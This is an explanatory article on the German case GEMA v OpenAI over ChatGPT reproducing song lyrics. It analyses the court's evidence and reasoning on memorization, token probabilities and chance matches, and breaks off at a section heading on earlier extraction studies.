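# ChatGPT's reproduction of German song lyrics: the evidence in GEMA v OpenAI and the research on memorization

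## The case and how a language model produces text

GEMA v OpenAI is a German copyright case about song lyrics that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reproduced on request. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society for music. The court held that two of the language models behind ChatGPT had memorized the lyrics of nine well-known songs, that the models therefore contained unlawful copies, and that ChatGPT made further copies when it answered simple questions with the lyrics. The judgment appeared as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), roughly "unlawful reproduction through the memorization of works in and by an AI language model".

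### The parties and the songs

GEMA manages rights for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers, according to Briefly's *German court rules against OpenAI in music copyright case*. It sued two companies in the OpenAI group. The published judgment omits their names, but HLC's case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists them as OpenAI Ireland Ltd and OpenAI LLC. OpenAI LLC, the American company, ran ChatGPT from its launch on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI Ireland Ltd took over the service for users in the European Economic Area on 14 December 2023.

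Kristina Bach wrote the words of "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey those of "Über den Wolken" and Jan Vetter those of "Junge". "Bochum" and "Männer" are by Herbert Grönemeyer. Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer wrote "36 Grad". The remaining three, "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", are by Rolf Zuckowski. At the end of 2024, all the lyricists signed special agreements that gave GEMA the exclusive right to the use of these lyrics in AI systems and the authority to sue on their behalf.

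GEMA chose the nine songs itself. OpenAI complained to the court that GEMA had deliberately picked a small part of its repertoire. The songs are among the best-known in the German language, so the case provides only limited evidence about song lyrics in general. Both sides agreed, however, that all nine lyrics were in the data on which OpenAI trained its models. This is unusually helpful, because outsiders who test a commercial model often have to guess what it was trained on.

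### The ruling and the appeal

GEMA first wrote to OpenAI's parent company on 19 December 2023, pointing to a notice on GEMA's website that opted its repertoire out of text and data mining, the automatic analysis of works, which EU and German law permits unless the rightholder objects. Its lawyers sent a formal warning letter on 6 November 2024, and CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* dates the lawsuit to 13 November. The hearing took place on 29 September 2025, six weeks before the judgment.

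The court issued two injunctions. One forbids the companies to reproduce the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models, as had happened in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The other forbids them to reproduce the lyrics in the chatbot's answers or make them available to the public through those answers, even in altered form. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how often and how extensively it used the lyrics and what it earned in the process. It owes damages, but the court left the amount open until GEMA has this information.

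OpenAI asked for at least six months to adapt its product, but the court granted no grace period. GEMA may enforce the injunctions before the judgment is final if it puts up security of €200,000 for each. OpenAI wanted the security to match its German revenue, arguing that a ban on copies inside the models would force it to stop operating in Germany.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' general right of personality by naming them as the writers of lines the chatbot had altered. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the claim failed on the facts because ChatGPT had credited the bands that perform the songs. For the other seven songs, the court reasoned that the right protects people against being credited with someone else's work, and these texts were still reworkings of the lyricists' own. It also found no effect on the lyricists serious enough to justify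 the claim. GEMA has to pay 20% of the costs.

On the day of the judgment, OpenAI said "we disagree" and that it was "considering next steps", according to Briefly. It also said that it respects the rights of creators and was having productive conversations with many organisations. OpenAI filed an appeal in early December 2025, according to *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026). The case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court under the number 6 U 3662/25 e. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de on GEMA's win before the Munich court against Suno, which makes an AI music generator.

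The judgment is therefore not final. However, a German appeal court normally works from the first court's findings of fact unless there are concrete reasons to doubt them, so the finding that the models had memorized the lyrics carries some weight on appeal. Questions of European law could also reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. GEMA had asked the Munich judges to refer the case there, but they declined because they saw no doubt about the law. A Hungarian case, C-250/25, had already brought related questions to the Court of Justice (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

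### From a prompt to an answer

The legal question of whether a model has memorized a lyric depends on technical facts. The parties agreed on much of how the technology works, and LG München I set out the agreed facts at the start of its judgment.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The model processes and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, software first splits the invented sentence "On Mondays the baker's dog sleeps under the blue piano" into tokens, most of them whole words here, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Both occurrences of "the" get the same number.

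Each token becomes a vector, a long row of numbers that stands for its meaning and its position in the text. The network's layers recalculate these vectors in turn. In each layer, an attention mechanism sets how strongly the other tokens influence each vector, so that "sleeps under" and "blue" can both affect what comes next. The numbers that govern these calculations are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody fully understands what each layer does, and GEMA and OpenAI agreed on this in the Munich case.

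The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by having the network predict the next token throughout an enormous amount of text. For example, the network receives "On Mondays the baker's dog sleeps under the blue" and calculates a probability for every token on the list. The next token in the text is "piano". The training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to "piano". The penalty is about 9.2 if that probability was 0.0001 and about 0.1 if it was 0.9. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It does this for every position in every text.

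Nothing in this procedure stores the sentence as a string of words, and OpenAI could fairly tell the court that its models contain no identifiable data record holding a particular lyric. But the penalty for a training text is lowest when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1, and such a model would reproduce the text exactly. Training therefore always pushes the model slightly towards reproducing the texts it is trained on. For most texts this has little effect, because the same parameters have to serve many other texts. The effect is greater for a text that appears on many websites and therefore many times in the training data. Both parties accepted this repetition as an explanation for matching outputs.

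OpenAI then trained its models further on selected prompts (the text that a user enters) and ideal answers to them. Human reviewers also compared answers and rated them for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness. This later training turns a network that continues text into a chatbot that answers questions. It also changes the parameters, whereas a user's question does not. OpenAI told the court that it uses this stage, among other measures, to make its models less likely to repeat training texts.

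When a question arrives, the model runs the same calculation as in training, without the corrections. It produces a raw score for every token on the list, and a formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from these probabilities, often with some randomness. The temperature is the setting that controls how often it picks less probable tokens. If z is the score of a token and T the temperature, then

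probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "under the blue": "piano" with a score of 5, "sofa" with 3 and "bench" with 2. The temperature changes their chances as follows.

| Temperature | piano | sofa | bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

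At temperature 0, the system always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and many systems first discard all but the few most probable tokens. The system adds the chosen token to the text, runs the whole text through the network again, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. People who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can set the temperature and request the probabilities calculated before temperature and random choice are applied, while ChatGPT users see only the finished text.

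Small chances of error at each token add up over a whole lyric. If a model gave every correct token of a 300-token lyric a probability of 99%, it would reproduce the lyric without an error in only about 5% of attempts (0.99 to the power of 300). At 99.9% per token, the figure is 74%. An answer with some wrong words can therefore come from a model for which the true lyric is the most probable continuation at every step. It can also come from a model that gives high probability to the chorus but has learned little more than the general drift of the verses, and the text alone does not always show which kind of model produced it.

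GEMA took the first view of ChatGPT's altered lyrics, arguing that the models held all nine texts complete and unchanged and that the errors came from the randomness OpenAI had chosen to add in decoding. OpenAI replied that its technology has no decoding algorithm downstream of the model. That is hard to reconcile with the agreed description of temperature and random choice, unless the two sides disagreed only about whether this step counts as part of the model. OpenAI also argued that probabilities do not exist in the model and arise only when it processes a user's input. That is true, but the parameters determine the probabilities for any given input, so the same input to the same model will yield the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences.

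### Memorization and regurgitation

GEMA asked the court to distinguish memorization from regurgitation. Memorization is a state of the model in which its parameters make it possible to reproduce a specific training text exactly or almost exactly. Regurgitation is an event in which the model outputs a training text exactly or almost exactly. If the model behind a chatbot would complete "On Mondays the baker's dog" with the rest of the invented sentence, it has memorized the sentence, even when nobody prompts it. It regurgitates the sentence when it produces it in a response.

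A model may have memorized a text that users never see, because no one enters a suitable prompt or because other software blocks the answer. A chatbot can also display a training text that its model has not memorized. The user may have pasted the text into the conversation, the chatbot may have fetched it from a website, or a very short phrase may match by chance. Anyone who cites an output as evidence of memorization has to rule out these other explanations first.

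OpenAI did not accept the distinction between memorization and regurgitation. It told LG München I that researchers use "memorization" only to mean that a model can generate, in response to certain inputs, content identical to training content, which OpenAI considers simply regurgitation. The distinction mattered because the injunction against copies in the models concerns a state of the model, while the injunction against ChatGPT's answers concerns the event of producing the text. If there were only the event, the first injunction would have nothing to prohibit.

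OpenAI's definition does not quite support its conclusion, because the ability to generate a text is already a lasting property of a model. The model keeps this ability between questions, and another model trained on other data may lack it. OpenAI's better argument was that such an ability is not a copy, since the parameters reflect patterns from the entire training data and no set of them represents any one lyric. The court rejected that argument too, on legal grounds. Before doing so, it had to find that the models had the ability, and it based that finding on ChatGPT's answers when GEMA's lawyers asked it for the songs.

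## What GEMA asked ChatGPT and what it answered

GEMA's lawyers used five short German prompts. In English, they are "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", "Who wrote the lyrics?", "What is the chorus of [song title]?", "Please also give me the first verse" and "Please also give me the second verse". LG München I described these prompts as very simple, and much of its ruling depends on that description. The prompts contain none of the song's text, apart from any words the lyrics share with the title, so a verse in the answer did not come from the user.

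GEMA first used such chats to prove that OpenAI had trained on its members' lyrics. When it filed the lawsuit in November 2024, GEMA said it aimed to show that OpenAI systematically uses its repertoire for training. Two months later, it argued in a Q&A, *Fragen und Antworten zu den KI-Klagen gegen Suno AI und Open AI* (2025), that ChatGPT can give the original lyrics without internet access, so OpenAI must have trained it on them. Once the training was undisputed, GEMA needed the chats to prove the harder point that the trained models still contained the lyrics.

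### The chatbot and the custom agents

The lawyers used several accounts to question model 4 through the ordinary chatbot and model 4o through custom agents. A custom agent is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with a role, written instructions and a choice of functions.

The instructions for GEMA's agents described the chatbot as an "expert in song lyrics" that knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The lawyers switched off web search in the agents so that ChatGPT could not fetch the lyrics from a website. The court recorded as undisputed that ChatGPT ran no web search in these chats, although it mentions a specific setting only for the agents.

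The instructions contained no lyrics, so they cannot have supplied the words of a chorus. They may still have affected the answers, because a chatbot told to give complete lyrics is probably less likely to refuse or to say that it cannot produce a verse, and may invent one instead. OpenAI objected that the instructions steered the model away from neutral behavior. The lawyers could have measured the effect by putting the same questions to 4o with and without the instructions, but the judgment mentions no such comparison.

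The court does not date the chats, but they had probably taken place by the end of 2024. The lyricists signed special agreements at that time, and the court read these as referring to the altered lyrics in the chats. OpenAI withdrew model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, so ordinary users there can no longer repeat the part of the test that used it.

### The exhibits

In German civil cases, the claimant's exhibits are usually labelled K, for *Kläger*. Exhibit K 1 contains the nine original lyrics. K 2 contains screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, with one chat per song. K 3 sets the answers beside the originals. OpenAI's defence and GEMA's reply also contain such comparisons, so the court had more than K 3 to work from.

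K 2 is the most important exhibit because the court used it both as the main evidence that the models had memorized the lyrics and as the record of the infringing answers. The injunction against ChatGPT's answers forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics "as happened in" K 2. GEMA needed only one answer per song to show infringement, but evidence about what a model has memorized would ideally include many more answers per song.

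GEMA later submitted screenshots of further tests as exhibits K 24, K 25 and K 44 to K 49. In another passage, the court starts its list of these exhibits at K 43 instead of K 44 and does not explain the difference.

### The nine answers

ChatGPT altered all nine lyrics, but the court found them all recognizable. For five songs, it considered the matching parts so large that they left no doubt. It did not quote ChatGPT's answers for these songs, count the matching words or describe the changes. For the other four, it relied on passages that ChatGPT had reproduced exactly, or almost exactly in the case of "Es schneit".

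| Song | Matching text | Length of the passage | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | Large parts of each lyric | Not stated | Changes that the court does not describe |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 words | Invented first verse |
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 words | Includes invented text |
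| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | About 75 words | Includes invented text |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, given three times | 34 words | Invented verses |

The court itself counted the words for "36 Grad" and "Männer". The other two figures are counts of the passages as they appear in the judgment.

The lawyers first asked ChatGPT for the chorus of "36 Grad", and it gave the chorus word for word. They then asked for the first verse, and ChatGPT invented one. A chatbot normally processes the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the correct chorus was already in the model's input when it produced the invented verse. OpenAI wanted the court to judge the two answers separately because they came from two prompts. The court treated the chat as a single output and held that the invented verse did not make the chorus less recognizable.

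The matching passage from "Männer" is the shortest of the four and the weakest evidence of memorization. Its four lines all begin with the title word and have a similar structure, so its 15 words include only 12 different ones. The passage from "Über den Wolken" is much stronger evidence. It has 14 lines, including an eight-line verse, and is the only one of the four in which the court identified a complete matching verse.

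ChatGPT's answer for "Es schneit" contained the chorus three times. The punctuation differed from the original, and ChatGPT spelled the last word three different ways, but the wording was otherwise the same each time. The second and third choruses are weaker evidence than the first, because the model could copy them from its own earlier text, which was by then part of its input.

In all four songs, a matching passage begins with the title, so GEMA's question supplied the passage's first one to three words. That gave the model a small start but does not account for the dozens of words that followed in "Über den Wolken" and "Es schneit".

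The court selected these passages for their originality, because copyright protects part of a work if that part is original in itself. OpenAI argued that the fragments of "36 Grad" and "Männer" might not qualify, so the court examined each passage's style. In "36 Grad", for example, it pointed to the rhyming pairs and the reversal of a common saying, and in "Männer" to the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. It needed only one recognizable original element in each answer, so the word counts are minimums, and the answers may contain other correct lines that the judgment does not mention.

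### Reports that the lyrics came back "almost verbatim"

ChatGPT invented verses for "36 Grad" and "Es schneit", and the court identified only four matching lines for "Männer". Summaries of the case often simplify this. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, an account of the ruling by the law firm deBandt, says the model could reproduce the lyrics "almost verbatim upon request". That may be true of some of the five songs in the first group, but it is wrong for "36 Grad" and "Es schneit" and doubtful for "Männer".

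The description is closer to GEMA's argument than to the court's finding. Conventus Law's *Germany* and Taylor Wessing (2025) both present near-verbatim reproduction as GEMA's argument. In its press release on the day of the judgment, which appears in PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court likewise attributes to GEMA the claim that the answers were largely faithful to the originals. The court itself concluded that the original elements of the lyrics were always recognizable in the answers.

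News coverage had blurred this difference before the ruling. An AFP report from the day of the hearing, SpaceDaily's *German music body sues OpenAI alleging copyright breaches* (2025), attributed to the court the statement that the chatbot had reproduced "large parts of the song lyrics faithfully". Readers could easily have mistaken this for a finding by the court.

Being recognizable is a much lower standard than being nearly word for word. A listener can recognize a song from its chorus even if every verse is wrong, which is roughly what happened with "Es schneit". In January 2025, GEMA itself listed unauthorized adaptations, which it called hallucinations, as an infringement separate from reproducing the original lyrics. In short, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five lyrics and at least one passage from each of the other four, and it altered all nine.

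### Repeat tests and guitar chords

In the further tests, the lawyers used three series of prompts. In one, they asked for the lyrics and, if ChatGPT had not named the writer, for the writer's name. In another, they asked for the chorus and, if necessary, the first or second verse. These two series largely repeated the questions in K 2.

The third series began with "Please give me the guitar chords for [song title]". If ChatGPT gave only the chords, the lawyers asked for the lyrics as well. This conditional follow-up suggests that some answers included the lyrics unasked, in which case a user who wanted only the chords could receive protected text. Websites for guitarists commonly print the chords above the words, and a model trained on such pages could learn to produce the two together. The judgment does not state how often ChatGPT included lyrics when asked only for chords.

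OpenAI argued that a copy in the legal sense must allow people to perceive the work repeatedly. The court did not think the law required this, but it also relied on these exhibits, in which GEMA had submitted further outputs for all nine lyrics. The court did not describe those outputs, so it is unclear whether the same choruses came back each time, whether the invented verses changed from one chat to the next, and whether the five songs in the first group were always as complete as in K 2.

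GEMA told the court that ChatGPT reproduced memorized text consistently and that random variation mainly affected the remarks before and after the lyrics. OpenAI replied that GEMA's own exhibits showed inconsistent results. For at least some of the songs, GEMA's description fits poorly with K 2, in which the lyrics themselves contain invented verses. Checking how stable the correct passages were would require access to the repeat tests, which the published judgment does not provide.

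### Gaps in the published record

The full exhibits remain in the court file. The judgment presents the chats for "Männer" and "36 Grad" as examples and quotes the matching passages for the second group of songs, but it contains nothing comparable for the five songs in the first group. Those five are GEMA's strongest evidence, and outsiders have to rely on the court's description of them. The court issued two confidentiality orders, on 25 June and 26 September 2025, and GEMA asked it to lift the secrecy. The court does not explain in the judgment what the orders cover.

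The number of attempts is also missing. K 2 contains one chat per song, and OpenAI complained that GEMA had tried its prompts several times. The court does not say whether the lawyers submitted the first answer they received, a typical one or the best of many. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a particular chorus exactly, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

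1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10% and n = 20, this probability is about 88%, so a tester who made 20 attempts would probably get a perfect screenshot of a chorus that the chatbot gets wrong nine times out of ten. A 10% success rate would still be strong evidence that the model had learned the chorus, because a model that hadn't would almost never produce the same 25 words in the same order. But such a low rate would weaken the court's statement that users could obtain the lyrics without difficulty.

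Failed attempts would be just as informative, but the judgment reports no refusals, no answers that only summarized the song, and no chats in which even the chorus was wrong. There may have been none, or GEMA's lawyers may have left them out, as claimants are generally free to do. OpenAI saves registered users' chats, so a more complete record may exist, but the judgment does not mention one.

The court held that both models contained all nine lyrics, but it does not state which model produced which answer, either in K 2 or in the repeat tests. The five more complete lyrics may, for example, have come mainly from one model and the four fragmentary ones from the other. K 2 has only one chat per song, and a chat normally uses one model, so K 2 alone can hardly show that all nine lyrics came from both models, though the repeat tests may. Readers also cannot tell which answers came from agents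 with the "expert" instructions.

The judgment reports no token probabilities for any of the nine songs, although GEMA asserted that the probabilities for memorized text were often close to 100%. A test through OpenAI's programming interface, which can provide these probabilities, could have shown whether the models gave the words they produced a probability near 100% or spread it across many plausible words. This would have been particularly useful for "36 Grad", where the model invented the first verse, because a screenshot cannot show whether the real verse was almost as probable or the model had never learned it.

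## How the court reasoned from the outputs to memorization

Without token probabilities, the court had to infer memorization from ChatGPT's answers. German civil judges weigh evidence freely and have to be convinced that a disputed fact is true. They need enough certainty to silence doubt for practical purposes, but not absolute certainty. LG München I explained why it was convinced in eight numbered paragraphs and mentioned no court-appointed expert.

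GEMA had argued that the court could find memorization on prima facie evidence, without full proof. German courts accept such evidence when experience shows that a certain kind of event typically has a certain cause. The other side must then show a serious possibility that this case was different. GEMA said that a system that is given lyrics and later outputs them has typically stored them. OpenAI replied that no such rule of experience exists for language models, and that it owed no further explanation because it had already described in detail how the models work. The court treated memorization as fully proved and did not rule on whether prima facie evidence would have been enough.

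### The steps of the inference

The court started from research showing that models can contain training data and that people can extract it. Both sides accepted that models at least occasionally produce text partly identical to their training data. The court then described two ways to prove memorization in a particular case, and chose the first. If the training data are known, one can compare them with the model's outputs, provided that the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. If they are not known, researchers can examine how much probability the model assigned to its output, for example by measuring perplexity, which is low when that probability is high.

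1. OpenAI trained the models on all nine lyrics, which it did not dispute.
2. GEMA's lawyers asked short questions that supplied none of the lyrics beyond the words of the titles.
3. ChatGPT gave answers in which the lyrics were clearly recognizable.
4. Questions this simple could not have provoked the answers.
5. The lyrics are too long and complex for chance to explain the answers.
6. The models had therefore memorized the lyrics.

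The court reasoned by elimination. If the words of a chorus did not come from the user or from chance, the model must have supplied them. To rule out chance, the court cited *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor that defends the same inference at greater length. The essay argues that a model can regurgitate a text only if training has encoded it in the model's parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be." It compares this to the detection of black holes, which astronomers cannot see but can infer from the radiation nearby. The comparison holds only if the chatbot had no other source for the text, so the undisputed absence of a web search was essential.

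The court also relied on its finding that the models contained the lyrics when it assessed ChatGPT's answers. Under German copyright law, a person who independently creates the same work as someone else does not infringe, which lawyers call double creation (*Doppelschöpfung*). OpenAI described its outputs as independent, original machine generation and argued that the usual standards for double creation did not suit them. The court replied that the models had not created anything independently, because they had been trained on the lyrics and contained them.

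### How unlikely a chance match is

Suppose that a model had not been trained on the chorus of "36 Grad" and had a one in ten chance of picking each correct word. This overstates its chances, because most points in a song allow far more than ten plausible words. The probability of getting all 25 words right would be (1/10)²⁵, or 10⁻²⁵. Even if the lawyers had asked a billion times, the probability of getting even one match would have been about one in ten quadrillion.

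This calculation treats the words as independent, like rolls of a ten-sided die. Words in a song depend on each other, since grammar, rhyme and common sayings all narrow the choice. The exact rule is

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The factor may be close to 1 for the last word of a familiar saying and below one in a thousand for an unusual image. To estimate the factors properly, one would need a similar model trained without the song, and the judgment reports no such test.

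Repetition also makes lyrics easier to predict. After two lines that begin with the same word, a model can begin a third the same way without knowing the song. The following table therefore leaves out the words of the title wherever they occur and immediate repetitions of a phrase. It shows the odds of a chance match if a model that had never seen the song got each remaining word right one time in ten, one in three or one in two. These rates are hypothetical.

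| Passage | Words | Words that remain | 1 in 10 per word | 1 in 3 per word | 1 in 2 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | 15 | 11 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 177,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| "36 Grad" | 25 | 21 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| "Es schneit" | 34 | 22 | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 31 billion | 1 in 4 million |
| "Über den Wolken" | About 75 | About 72 | 1 in 10⁷² | 1 in 2 × 10³⁴ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

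A rate of one in two is far too high for the nouns and verbs of a song, so chance is a poor explanation even for "Männer". The case against chance is much stronger for "Über den Wolken", where no reasonable assumption makes chance plausible. Researchers often require a match of at least 50 tokens before they call it memorization. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, 50 tokens averaged about 25 words in one English-language collection. The chorus of "36 Grad" is about that long, but the passage from "Männer" is much shorter.

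The court did not distinguish between the songs in this way. It excluded chance because the lyrics were long and complex. However, the likelihood of a chance match depends on the length of the matching passage, not the length of the whole song. This makes little difference for the five songs of which ChatGPT reproduced large parts, but it weakens the court's reasoning for "Männer".

OpenAI told the court that its models generate statistically likely sequences of tokens, using patterns learned from the entire training data. The court dismissed "statistical regularities" together with chance, but they are different explanations. A model that had learned the general patterns of German pop songs could produce a typical line that happens to exist. This might explain a cliché, but not an eight-line verse with its own images, because general patterns fit countless other verses equally well.

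A verse can also be statistically likely because it appeared many times in the training data. Both parties accepted that this happens. In that case, the statistical explanation describes how memorization happens, so it is not an alternative to memorization.

The invented verses in GEMA's exhibits provide some support for the court's reasoning. When ChatGPT made up a verse for "36 Grad", it had the title, the chorus and everything it had learned about pop lyrics, yet the verse did not match the original. General knowledge of the genre was evidently not enough to produce the real words. A planned control would have been better, such as asking for the lyrics of several songs that were certainly not in the training data.

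### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI raised four objections to the evidence, including that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had biased the custom agents by making them experts in song lyrics. It had made a similar argument against *The New York Times* in January 2024, shortly after the newspaper sued over regurgitated articles. According to a statement quoted by Cooper and Grimmelmann, OpenAI suspected that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts."

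The Munich court answered both complaints by saying that such simple prompts had not provoked the outputs. It did not discuss the number of attempts or return to the agents' instructions in its reasons. Its answer is still sound on memorization, because neither repeated attempts nor the role of expert supplies the words of a song. The role is also the same for every song, so it cannot explain why ChatGPT gave the right chorus for this one.

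OpenAI also argued that GEMA's own exhibits showed inconsistent outputs. The court did not address this argument when it found that the models had memorized the lyrics. It came closest later, when it considered whether people could perceive the lyrics by means of the models and held that difficulty in perceiving a work does not rule out a copy. A chatbot that picks tokens partly at random would be expected to give inconsistent outputs. If it reproduces a chorus correctly in one chat, that is still evidence of memorization even if it gets the chorus wrong in the next, although a model that usually gets it wrong has learned it less firmly.

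A test with the temperature set to 0 would have removed most of this randomness. GEMA pointed out that users can come close to such a setting. OpenAI replied that always choosing the most probable token can make a model repeat text in a loop, and that the models behind ChatGPT do not support this. But users of the programming interface can set the temperature themselves, and the judgment mentions no such test by either side.

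OpenAI's remaining objection was that nearly all the outputs were hallucinations, meaning false or invented text, rather than regurgitations. The court answered that the lyrics were still recognizable. Recognizability is the legal test for whether an altered text infringes copyright, but it does not fully answer a factual objection about where the words came from. A better answer is that a single output can contain both invented and regurgitated text. In the "36 Grad" chat, the first verse was invented and the chorus was exact. Hallucination does not explain the exact chorus, although the invented verse counts against the idea that the model had memorized the whole song.

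### The 13-question puzzle

OpenAI submitted its own example to show that a user can make ChatGPT produce protected lyrics. The prompt contained a puzzle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer, and an instruction to join the answers into a sentence, in lower case and without any introduction.

The tasks had nothing to do with music. One asked for another word for "without breath", which gives "atemlos". Another asked for six times six. A third told the model to take the German word *Laufrad*, remove *Lauf* and add a G, which gives "Grad". Others asked for a grammatical article, the abbreviation of an international bank and the surname of a football goalkeeper. The answers, read in order, formed the first two lines of the chorus of "Atemlos", interrupted by four words from the chorus of "36 Grad". (The court counted these four words as two lines, although it printed them as one when it quoted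 the chorus elsewhere.)

OpenAI used an example to argue that a matching output does not prove that the model contains the text, because the user may have steered the model to it. The court agreed that users can provoke outputs, but found that the example made GEMA's approach look more plausible. OpenAI's example had required many complicated instructions that led away from the meaning of the songs, while GEMA's lawyers had simply asked for the lyrics.

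OpenAI's puzzle differs from GEMA's questions because its prompt supplies the information needed for the answer. The clues determine each word, so a model that had never seen either song could solve the puzzle with some general knowledge. The prompt has about 180 words and produces 13, while GEMA's question about the chorus of "36 Grad" has seven words in German, including the two-word title, and produced 25.

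Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss a similar argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick also infringes copyright, because one can find any newspaper article in it by measuring it precisely enough and translating the result into English with a suitable rule. They answer that the article is in the rule, not the toothpick. They also asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening words of a *Star Trek* series, and then a parody about a diner that they had just written. It repeated both equally well, so repeating the real text was not evidence of memorization, even though that text was probably in the training data.

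OpenAI's puzzle belongs with these examples. The court went slightly too far when it wrote that the puzzle supported the finding that the model had memorized the lyrics. Any well-informed model could solve it, so it is no evidence either way. The puzzle helped GEMA only by showing how much a user has to steer the model when the words must come from the prompt.

### Whether the models contained the lyrics "completely"

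The court defined memorization as a complete transfer of training data into the model's parameters. When it later rejected OpenAI's text and data mining defence, it stated that the lyrics had been taken into the parameters "completely" (*vollständig*). This claim is stronger than the court's evidence for four of the nine songs, for which it discussed only partial passages. It also goes beyond the definition in the essay the court cited, in which Cooper and Grimmelmann require only that someone can reconstruct an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of a training text.

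A model may have memorized a verse even when it outputs an invented one in its place. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something it was trained on. But GEMA had to prove its claim, so the mere possibility that the model had memorized a verse was not enough.

GEMA blamed the errors on randomness in decoding. Randomness could easily explain an occasional wrong word, but it is a poor explanation for a whole invented verse, at least if the probabilities for memorized text were as close to 100% as GEMA said. For example, if the first token of the real verse had a probability of 99%, ChatGPT would start the verse wrongly in only about one chat in a hundred. GEMA's explanation is still possible, because one early error can lead to more errors in the rest of a verse. The simpler explanation for the "36 Grad" chat is that the model had memorized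 the chorus much better than the verse.

The court cited the repeat tests only to show that people could obtain the lyrics repeatedly. One of the later answers, or several answers combined, may supply the verses missing from the first set. But the court did not say that any of them contained a missing verse, and it did not rely on them when it used the word "completely". The published judgment therefore leaves the claim unproved for "36 Grad", "Männer", "Über den Wolken" and "Es schneit".

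The ruling probably does not depend on whether the models memorized the lyrics in full. The injunction forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models "in whole or in part", and elsewhere the court considered it enough that a model can generate likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. The evidence supports the narrower finding that the models had memorized large parts of five lyrics and at least a chorus or verse of three others, with "Männer" as the doubtful case. The difference could still affect damages, which GEMA will calculate from OpenAI's report on the extent of its use. According to GEMA, that report has to include how much of each work OpenAI used.

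### Negligence and what OpenAI knew

The court also used memorization research to decide whether OpenAI was at fault. Under German copyright law, an infringer who acted neither intentionally nor negligently can sometimes pay compensation instead of complying with an injunction, if compliance would cause disproportionate harm. OpenAI claimed this right and denied owing damages, which also require fault.

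The court held that OpenAI had been at least negligent. Anyone who uses protected works must check carefully whether the use is allowed, and in the court's view OpenAI had known since 2021 that its models memorized training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a study published that year. OpenAI helped them confirm that more than 600 samples came word for word from the training data, and one co-author worked at OpenAI when the study appeared. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted a considerable amount of training text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and informed OpenAI before publishing.

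These studies are better evidence of negligence than of memorization in this case. They concern older models, so they cannot show that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had memorized "Atemlos". But OpenAI was negligent because it knew of the risk and trained on protected texts anyway, even if it did not know which songs its models would retain. The 2021 study is the stronger evidence of this because it appeared before both models were released. The 2023 study appeared after GPT-4 was released and about six months before GPT-4o.

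OpenAI's own account also supports this conclusion. The company described regurgitation as a "rare bug" that it was continually working to fix. It disputed how often the problem occurs but did not dispute that it knew of it.

OpenAI also argued that it had made an excusable mistake about the law. The court accepted that the highest courts had not yet settled the scope of the reproduction right and the text and data mining exception, and that legal scholars had no clear majority view. But such a mistake excuses a company only if it had no reason to expect a court to disagree with it, and OpenAI had not even claimed to have taken legal advice.

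The court also counted OpenAI's knowledge against its request for time to adapt its product. OpenAI had known about these particular lyrics at least since GEMA's warning letter of November 2024. It estimated that training a new model takes six months, and the court observed that it could have trained one in the year since the letter.

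## How researchers measure memorization, and how GEMA's test compares

The Munich court compared ChatGPT's answers with lyrics that both sides agreed were in the training data. Researchers make the same basic comparison, but usually prompt the model with the opening of a text rather than its title. They also calculate the probability the model assigned to the correct words, and the more careful studies repeat the test on texts the model never saw. The judgment reports none of these steps for GEMA's test, though some matter much more than others.

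### Early extractions from OpenAI's models

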